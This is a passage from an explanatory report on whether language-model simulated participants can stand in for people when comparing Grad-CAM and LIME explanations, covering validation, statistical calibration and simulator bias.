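None of the five studies compared two attribution methods. When a study included attributions, the language models received them as written numbers, not heatmaps. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues left saliency maps to future work, and Poché and colleagues worked only with text. The three papers therefore provide no direct evidence that simulated users can choose between Grad-CAM and LIME maps.

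### Validating simulated participants

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to justify simulated participants. One is heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a language model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which design to test on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis, because agreement in past studies doesn't guarantee that the next result will be free of systematic bias.

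Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated result would be about as likely when people had shown no significant effect as when they had shown one. Such false positives are especially dangerous when comparing similar saliency methods, because "no difference" is often the correct answer.

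Statistical calibration, the approach Hullman and colleagues prefer for confirmatory research, keeps some real participants and uses their answers to correct the simulated ones. In a simple version, people and a language model judge the same shared cases, and the language model also judges a much larger set. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

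where $\bar Y$ is the human result on the shared cases, $\bar f_{\text{shared}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{large}}$ are the simulated results on the two sets, and $\lambda$ is a weight that reflects how well the simulated answers predict the human ones.

Suppose people do 4 points better with Grad-CAM on the shared photographs, while the simulated users do 1 point better with LIME. On the large set, the simulated users do only half a point better with LIME. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $4 + (-0.5 + 1) = 4.5$ points in favour of Grad-CAM. The language model's bias towards LIME cancels out, and its answers only adjust for the shared photographs being slightly unusual. This works if the shared photographs are a random sample of the same population as the large set.

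With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large simulated set, the number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of roughly $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by about 9%, and a correlation of 0.7 by about 49%. Luck strongly affects a single right-or-wrong judgement, so a low correlation is more realistic for the bird experiment, and the charity would still need most of its participants.

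*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users directly against people, though as customers of an AI agent and not as readers of explanations. The agent handled retail requests such as returns. Changing only the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than any between attribution methods in Kares and colleagues' experiment. This might not change how agents rank, because the shift could be the same for every agent, but the study kept the agent fixed and so did not test this.

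Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people from four countries. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the first difference is an artefact, because they sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and the agent probably failed all five on some tasks by chance. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A charity with volunteers of many ages and backgrounds can't assume that one simulated user represents them all.

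### What each substitute can screen for

| Substitute | What it can detect | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks | Maps that barely change when the model does | Whether a map that changes is correct |
| Deletion and insertion | Maps whose top pixels have little effect on the output | Whether people can use the map |
| Localisation | Maps that miss a planted clue in a known position | The quality of a map when nobody knows what the model uses |
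| Simulated users | Confusing instructions, questions that need no map, large differences between unlike explanations | Which of two similar maps helps people more |
| Simulated users with statistical calibration | The same differences as an experiment with people, with somewhat fewer participants | Anything without real answers to correct the simulated ones |

The charity could start by randomising its classifier's weights and checking that the Grad-CAM and LIME maps change. It could then train a test classifier to rely on a planted mark and check whether each method highlights the mark. A method that fails both checks on the charity's own photographs is not worth testing on volunteers. The charity should still test a method that scores only slightly lower on deletion, because small differences in these metrics have predicted human performance poorly.

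Simulated users would be most useful just before the experiment. If a language model can judge the labels as well without a map as with one, the reference pictures may make the task too easy. If it misreads the instructions, some volunteers may too. The charity can fix these problems for a few dollars, then recruit people to compare Grad-CAM with LIME.
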